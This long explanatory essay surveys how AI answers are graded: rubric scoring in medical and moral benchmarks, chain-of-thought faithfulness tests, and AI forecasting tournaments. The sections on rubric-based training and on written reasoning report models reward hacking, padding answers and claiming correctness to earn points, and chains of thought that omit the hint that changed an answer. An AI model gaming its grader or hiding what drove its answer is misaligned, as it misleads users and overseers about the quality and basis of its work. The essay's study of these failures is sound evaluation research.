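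The students might have suspected that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the original medical experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

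Outcomes can sometimes help in judging a decision. As Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result is a fair reason for suspicion when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Luck also averages out over many decisions, so a long record of results can reveal skill. But a region closes a maternity ward only once, and for a single decision like that, the reasoning may be the best evidence available, if graders can recognise good reasoning. They can check each step of an argument, mark the finished answer against a rubric, or read the working that a model writes before it answers.

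### Checking each step

Researchers first compared step-by-step grading with answer grading in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that feedback on final answers was an efficient way to get correct answers, but that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped produce correct reasoning. Its best system reduced the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one grader on the steps and another on final answers, then used each to select the most promising of many solutions to the same problem. The step grader selected a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader.

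The 2022 paper recommends grading outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and grading the process elsewhere. Unfortunately, the steps of the process are hardest to check on the same questions where outcomes are hardest to check. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, and competent checkers nearly always agree on which. If every step follows, the conclusion is true whenever the assumptions are.

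An argument about a maternity ward might rest on claims that are each only probable, such as that large hospitals have fewer complications, that the difference comes from their night specialists, and that this region would benefit as much as others have. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an argument can be weak even when a grader finds every step plausible. The argument may also omit something decisive. And logic alone can't settle how long a drive is acceptable in exchange for a safer birth.

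### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric deals with omissions by listing in advance what a good answer should contain. An expert writes the criteria for each question and gives each one a weight, with negative weights for things the answer should avoid. A person or an AI judge then decides which criteria the answer meets. A common formula is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

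Suppose a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks an AI system about a severe headache and blurred vision. These can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that needs urgent treatment. Answer A uses three plain sentences to tell her to go to hospital now and explain why. Answer B is long and informative, but advises her to mention the symptoms at her appointment next week.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
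|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to hospital now | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Names pre-eclampsia as a possible cause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks about her blood pressure | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains which painkillers are safe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests rest and fluids | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 14 |

The dangerous answer scores 70% and the safe one 55%, even though the most important criterion is worth twice as much as any other. That criterion would have to be worth more than 9 points for the safe answer to score higher. The author could instead subtract points for advising delay, but only after foreseeing this mistake.

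### HealthBench and MoReBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) describes 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians from 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject found in real ones. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. The models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

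GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, which is a modest standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since the physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, this amounts to a kappa a little under 0.4.

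Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so harsh or lenient grading was not the main source of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when a conversation had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test authors could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing facts, though Borgohain and Mariathas could not identify a cause for most of it.

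*MoReBench* (2025) applies rubrics to contested questions. Its 1,000 moral dilemmas range from whether to eat a friend's unappetising meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed them. The 23,018 criteria are weighted from −3 to +3 and include noticing who would be affected and explaining how competing considerations trade off. A response scores 100 if it meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one.

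A moral rubric should not favor one side in advance. To test for this bias, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. A test of 30 cases could miss a modest bias, but this is better evidence of fairness than most rubrics have. Two experts who checked the same responses against the criteria reached a kappa of 0.75, much higher agreement than the HealthBench physicians reached. This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, which is easier than agreeing on what the criteria should be.

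Fourteen models satisfied an average of 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those on weighing considerations against each other. Their scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, programming or Arena votes. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, possibly because smaller models write out more of their thinking and so meet more criteria. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average response length in characters. A model that scores 60 with 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that scores 40 with 1,000. After this correction, the largest models led in most families. The correction is crude because it assumes that a response twice as long needs to be twice as good, but the change in ranking shows how much length affected the original ranking.

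### Training a model on its rubric score

Developers now train models to raise their rubric scores, which is a severe test of whether the scores track quality. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions, then had three leading AI models compare its answers with those it gave before training. These judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

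The weighting of the rubrics partly explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention, but not all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its performance on the others got slightly worse.

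Lenient grading made matters worse. When GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited at the start of training and 65% at the end. It often accepted an answer that did only one of two things a criterion required. With a stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality fell roughly half as much.

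*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up points, as in the example of the pregnant woman. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on for judging whether an answer gets the main decision right. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

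The paper also measured the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the rubric score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on such a score therefore rewards mentioning relevant items much more than getting the recommendation right.

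One remedy is to group related criteria and award their points only if the answer meets all of them. In the pre-eclampsia example, the instruction to go to hospital, the explanation and the plain language could form one group worth 11 points. Answer A would keep its 11 points, while Answer B would fall from 14 to 9. In the experiment, grouping the criteria without rewording them raised the score for getting the decision right from 26.0 to 34.9. The paper's full method, which also cancels a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score worked equally well in medicine, but shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped. None of these remedies brought the model back to the 54.1 it had scored before training.

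The evidence therefore suggests that medical answers can get worse while their rubric scores rise. AI judges, not patients, rated the answers, and those judges have faults. But they usually favour long answers and in these experiments preferred the shorter ones, so that bias does not explain the result. In the same paper, quality fell less in science and conversation than in medicine, and it rose in creative and professional writing.

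Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also report that some qualities systematically decline as the total rubric score rises. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned credit by stating that they were correct. For 41.2% of questions, all eight of one trained model's answers received full marks, so the scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones. The paper's remedy is to make the judge quote the passage that meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. It also tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another company. A tester who only wants to measure a model can similarly keep some criteria secret and have a second judge grade without the rubric.

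### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It seems an ideal thing to grade, because it might show how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model chose another option without the hint and C with it, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint:

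faithfulness = answers that changed and acknowledged the hint / all answers that changed

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning gave the real grounds for the answer in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the remaining cases, it gave other grounds. These misleading explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a grader who valued thoroughness might have given them higher marks.

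Young ran a similar test on twelve models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 answers that followed a wrong hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

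Anthropic later reported that it had stopped relying on this test because its recent models hardly used the hints any more. The newest follow-up, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes this. A researcher used an automated system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to test thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, and all of them still followed hints to some extent. They were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some models may have solved the problem themselves on the second attempt, but the gap was still 19 points after the researcher excluded questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. A correct hint gives the model a right answer to defend, so its argument may contain no mistake that would make a grader suspicious.

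The exact percentages may not be reliable. Young found 74.8% faithfulness for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. The follow-up could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1 either. When two AI judges read the same transcripts in the follow-up, Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Companies also release only a summary of the reasoning for many of the latest models, so an omission may come from the summary. All these studies found that models sometimes leave out something that changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without any planted hints.

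METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* replies that most safety work doesn't need complete faithfulness. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning, rather than as a report on everything that influenced the model. This argument is good for long calculations, where a model may depend on what it has written down, but weaker for a question such as whether to close the ward, which a model could decide immediately and then justify.

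Whether unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the grade is for. If the health authority has checked an argument and found it sound, it can act on the argument regardless of how the system came up with it. But to decide whether to trust the system's next recommendation, the authority needs to know what produced this one, and it can learn little about that from high marks for a justification written afterwards.

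### How reliably people grade reasoning

American intelligence agencies have graded reasoning for years, because they often cannot wait to see whether an assessment was right. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, they adopted common analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the directive's five main standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on the available intelligence, and it must follow rules for good analytic work, such as separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations.

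In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind the directive: that raters can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture what matters in good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested the first by having fifteen trained raters use a rubric based on ICD 203 to grade 64 reports on invented cases. Individual ratings had poor reliability even after the raters practised together, but averages across several raters had good to excellent reliability. The researchers recommend at least three raters per report.

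A standard formula, named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, shows why three can be enough. If one rater's reliability is *ρ*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, averaging the grades of three raters raises it to 0.67, and averaging ten raises it to 0.87. As with expert panels, averaging does not remove errors the raters share, such as a preference for neat headings. The result therefore supports the first assumption for groups of raters but leaves the other two open. Testing the third would require comparing the grades with what later happened.

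### What a grade for reasoning rewards by mistake

Rubrics favour the reasoning their authors expected. An experienced midwife may recognise an emergency from two details and act, but miss the marks a rubric gives for the seven questions a student would ask first. An AI system that finds a better argument than the author's gets no credit for it and loses the points for the author's argument. Rubrics also favour anyone who knows how the author thinks, as when EuroExec's experts answered questions whose checklists they had written.

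Reasoning can also look thorough without affecting the conclusion. A system that has already settled on closure can add a section on alternatives, a list of uncertainties and a paragraph on the families who live furthest away. If marks depend only on whether these topics appear, the system earns them even if none of the topics could have changed its recommendation.

On contested questions, the grade depends on the rubric writer's idea of good reasoning. About 72% of *MoReBench*'s experts lived in the United States or Britain. Its criteria reward concrete guidance. Two Claude models satisfied only 32% and 39% of the helpfulness criteria because they tended to offer detached analysis and careful compromise. Some philosophers would consider that a fault, while others would say an adviser should leave the decision to the person who has to live with it. Asking reviewers from different traditions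 to revise each rubric would help, as would publishing the criteria so readers can see which view of good advice the grades reflect.

### Changing a premise

A tester can find out whether a stated reason matters by changing it. If the analysis cites a forty-minute drive as an important consideration, the tester can submit the same case with a drive of ninety minutes, and then of three hours. If the recommendation never changes, that suggests the drive did not influence it. One unchanged answer is weak evidence, because the case for closure might be strong enough to outweigh a ninety-minute drive. The change must therefore be large enough to alter the conclusion of anyone who took the reason seriously. It also helps to change an irrelevant detail, such as the region's name, which should not affect the recommendation.

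Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, cutting short or rewording their chains of thought or inserting mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied considerably by task. A grader should therefore run the test on the kind of question being graded, because a model whose answers depend on its written reasoning in arithmetic may not rely on that reasoning when it gives advice.

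Such tests measure whether a conclusion depends on the stated reasons, not whether the reasons are good. A system could respond to every change in the length of the drive and still give it far too little weight. For some parts of an argument, a tester can also ensure that the visible steps produce the answer. Young describes a method from Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a computer program whose output becomes the answer. The health authority could require this method for estimating how many women would give birth on the way to the larger hospital. It could then check the program's assumptions about distance, weather and the length of labour one at a time, but it would still have to decide for itself how many such births are acceptable.

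## Waiting for events to settle the question

Expert panels, voters, AI judges and rubrics all substitute somebody's opinion for the correct answer. When a future event will settle a question, a tester can instead wait for it and grade the forecast with a proper scoring rule, so a confident tone or extra length won't affect the result. Waiting is impractical if the event is ten years away, so testers give the system hundreds of questions that will resolve within weeks or months and use its average score to estimate how well it forecasts.

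### From a written question to a score

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament called FutureEval for bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and submit forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season that began in January 2026, in which 173 bots competed.

Question writers first have to turn a topic into a question that a stranger could settle later. Instead of asking whether Tesla is doing well, they might ask how many vehicles it will deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Each question comes with criteria for deciding the answer. For example, a question about the average American petrol price in April 2026 resolved at $4.103 a gallon, according to official figures. Careful wording still fails sometimes, and Metaculus annulled 30 of the season's 327 questions. An unnoticed wrong resolution is worse than an annulment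 because it rewards the wrong forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolved the questions in an earlier dataset.

Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered a random sample of about a third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The comparison between the bots and the forecasters uses 99 questions.

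Metaculus scores one side against the other by comparing the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or −15. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or +29. This logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Metaculus gives an example from an earlier season, a question about bots' performance in one of its own competitions. The professionals put the chance at 0.7%, the bots put it at 81%, and the event happened. The formula gives the bots 475 points for that question alone, enough to move an average over 99 questions by almost 5 points.

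Each side's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots for the bot team by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. If it chose and scored them on the same questions, the luck that helped them get chosen would also raise the team's score. Luck raises a published rating in the same way when a developer publishes only the best of 27.

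A tournament can still mistakenly reward something other than good judgment. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the fractions in between. This raised their scores but required no insight into aircraft deliveries. The professionals couldn't do this because they had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus finds such a question, it changes the format to accept only whole numbers.

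Calibration alone is a poor way to compare forecasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the candidates. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one favourite in five won instead of one in ten, but the forecast is much more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

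### How many questions it takes

A proper scoring rule favours the better forecaster on average, but luck can hide the difference for a long time. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. Anna says 60% and Ben says 70%. If the event happens, Ben's Brier score is better than Anna's by 0.07, and if it doesn't, his score is worse by 0.13. Anna's average advantage is

0.4 × 0.13 − 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.01

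On any one question, Ben has a 60% chance of getting the better score, even though his forecast is worse. The gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.098, which is nearly ten times Anna's average advantage. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this noise by √n. For Anna's lead to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, the number of questions must be

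n = (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 380

After 100 questions, Ben would still be ahead about 13% of the time. Anna would need 380 questions for a 50% chance of a lead that passes the threshold, and about twice as many for an 80% chance.

More generally, if one forecaster states the true chance *q* and the other is always off by *d*, the threshold is

n = 16q(1 − q) / d²

Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. At a true chance of 60%, an error of 5 percentage points takes about 1,540 questions to detect, while an error of 20 points takes 96. A season with 99 shared questions can reveal large differences between two teams, but the best forecasters may differ by much less.

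### Professionals against bots since 2024

Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives the results of the first four seasons in which professionals took part, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) adds the latest season. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two teams were equally good. The spring 2026 value is double the one-sided 0.247 that Metaculus published, which makes it two-sided like the others.

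| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, an average score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. An average of −0.26 means they typically gave it about 0.26% less.

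The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The improvement from spring to summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The earlier decline may be misleading, because the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the professionals tend to have a larger lead on those.

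The teams could still differ in skill despite a p-value of 0.935. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have had a real lead of almost 5 points or been slightly behind. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions that season, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in summer, far worse than a team of the ten best bots.

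Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots.

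### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A tournament compares forecasters who answer the same questions in the same months, whereas ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems that arrive at different times with people who made their forecasts in 2024. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (*ForecastBench*, 2025) designed it to use only questions about future events. As Epoch AI points out, a model can't have learned the answers in training if nobody knows them yet.

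Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data, such as whether a share price will rise or whether armed conflict in a region will increase. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), systems submit forecasts every two weeks and a program checks every night for newly resolved questions.

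Raw Brier scores would favour systems that happened to get easy questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a correction for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own penalty. With *p* for the forecast, *m* for the market price on the day forecasts are due and *x* for the outcome:

adjusted score = (p − x)² − (m − x)²

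If the market probability is 80%, a system forecasts 90% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04, or −0.03. A negative score means the forecast was better than the market's. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model. The model treats each penalty as the sum of a forecaster's usual error and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. Leaderboards use a similar method to rate AI models that have never faced each other.

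To make the results easier to read, the institute adds back the average difficulty and converts the total to a Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. On a single question, the index is linear in the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. When a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the index is not a proper score. The ranking is unaffected because the institute averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

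New systems have to wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, which gives more market questions time to resolve. A preliminary leaderboard ranks them after about ten days, but only on dataset questions. Rankings can still change after the 50 days. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), cites the institute's finding that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions at that point stay there.

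Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the human benchmark on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did in April.

### The dispute about parity

The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 of them answered one round of questions, and ForecastBench still uses the median of their forecasts.

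In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The strongest came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of judgment because they often concern unusual events for which a system can't simply look up past frequencies.

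The announcement came earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's central projection. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had extrapolated the trend to parity in May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim when there is little data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and together these carry as much weight in the overall score as their 521 resolved dataset questions. By the formula for Anna and Ben, 57 questions with a true chance of 60% would be enough to detect an error of about 26 percentage points. The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

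A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that steadily improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters in 2024 also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute concedes the main point about the old baseline.

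The difficulty adjustment is supposed to make results from 2024 and 2026 comparable. For market questions, it assumes that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both years. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders use AI, the comparison underrates the newer systems, and if markets have become less accurate, it overrates them.

The baseline helps the superforecasters because it is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report noted that it compares this median with a single AI model. Cassi's system, the current leader, combines several models, so this objection applies less to it than to a single chatbot.

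Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the rate cut in September 2025, they gave it a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low nineties. But at a market price of 92%, their advantage would be only 0.006 Brier points, so one such success is weak evidence of skill.

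New forecasts from superforecasters would be much more informative. The institute announced another round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* when he wrote that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He considers conditional and causal forecasts an open problem.

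### What copying the market scores

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculated the score they would get by submitting this price unchanged, and calls it the copier line. In August 2026 it was 70.93 on the Brier Index, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters on market questions. Copying the price would therefore have closed about four-fifths of the gap between the score for always answering 50% and the top score. Dominus publishes under a pseudonym, but the data and code are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

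The institute's own baseline models scored much higher when the prompt included the price. On the same questions, their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still if they had just given the price as their answer.

Dominus then tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) seemed to do better, but with so many tests, some entries will look better by luck. If the other 85 entries were all exactly as good as the market, 95% confidence intervals would wrongly put 2.5% of them, or about two, above it.

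The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a standard correction for this problem. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the *k*-th smallest a threshold of 0.05 × k/527. The smallest p-value was 0.004, well above its threshold of 0.000095. After this correction, no entry beat the market. Dominus still considers the two uncorrected results worth reporting, because other people had named Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis began.

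Dominus reports that 442 entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due. The price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 instead of 0.0767 on 3,175 questions, so an entry could lose to the newer price without losing to the one it saw. A simpler comparison that allows for this difference puts 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries at or below the copier line. Most systems still seem to add nothing to the price, but the exact number depends on which price is used.

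This is consistent with the claim of parity, since Cassi's system and the superforecasters may be equally good while both are only slightly better than the market. But the score of 76.6 is weaker evidence of independent judgment than a reader might assume, because most of it could be obtained from information in the prompt.

It is harder to establish whether the systems copy the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market. But a good forecaster will often agree with an accurate market, and the superforecasters used the price too; one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

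The index also cannot be used to compare scores from different dates. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market had not changed. It fell because the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions before converting to the index, and that average had risen.

Dominus recommends drawing the copier line on the leaderboard and reporting the adjusted score. Paleka and colleagues proposed much the same remedy a year earlier. They suggested measuring how much a system outperforms the human crowd and openly giving the system the market price, since copying it would then earn no credit.

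### Leakage in tests on past events

Developers who want results the same day use backtesting. They ask the system about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to what people knew beforehand. Backtesting fails when there is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches the system.

The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could include this question because she had already died. But a system that knew the test took place in 2025 could infer that the answer was no without knowing anything about her health, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before her 100th birthday in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid this by including only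 questions that they could have settled by now, whichever answer turned out to be correct.

Search engines leak later knowledge less obviously, through how they rank older pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and excluded everything after 2019, a prominent result explained how the US Electoral College works. That date became strongly associated with the Electoral College only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but the search engine's ranking reflected the association anyway. A tester can avoid this by using an archive of reliably dated pages and a search method that does not draw on later knowledge, although it may find fewer useful pages.

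The model's memory is a third source of leakage, because developers' stated training cutoffs are not always exact and the training data may include later events. The safest remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's release. Telling a model to ignore outcomes it saw in training is not enough. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which models told to do this had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that had not seen the outcomes.

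Even slight leakage can matter when the top scores are close. Metaculus describes a backtest in which a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaked information had eliminated the system's error on 3% of the questions, that would account for its lead. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, where leakage was impossible, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

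### Linked questions

The estimate of 380 questions assumes that the questions are independent, but a single event can settle many of them together. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 that has to forecast American politics and economics in 2025. The answers to many questions, including whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended partly on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who was right about the election would look skilful on all of them.

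The formula for the effective number of independent experts also applies here. If the results of every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.05, 100 questions provide as much evidence as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17, independent ones. Adding more questions could never raise that number above 20. The problem is smaller in real tournaments, because most questions about aircraft deliveries have little to do with those about elections, but the number of questions still overstates the amount of evidence.

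Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters lead either way. They had been more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. Those races account for about 0.012 of the 0.015-point lead. This could reflect a better understanding of each state or one correct guess about a national swing to the Democrats, and we can't tell which from 16 races held on the same day.

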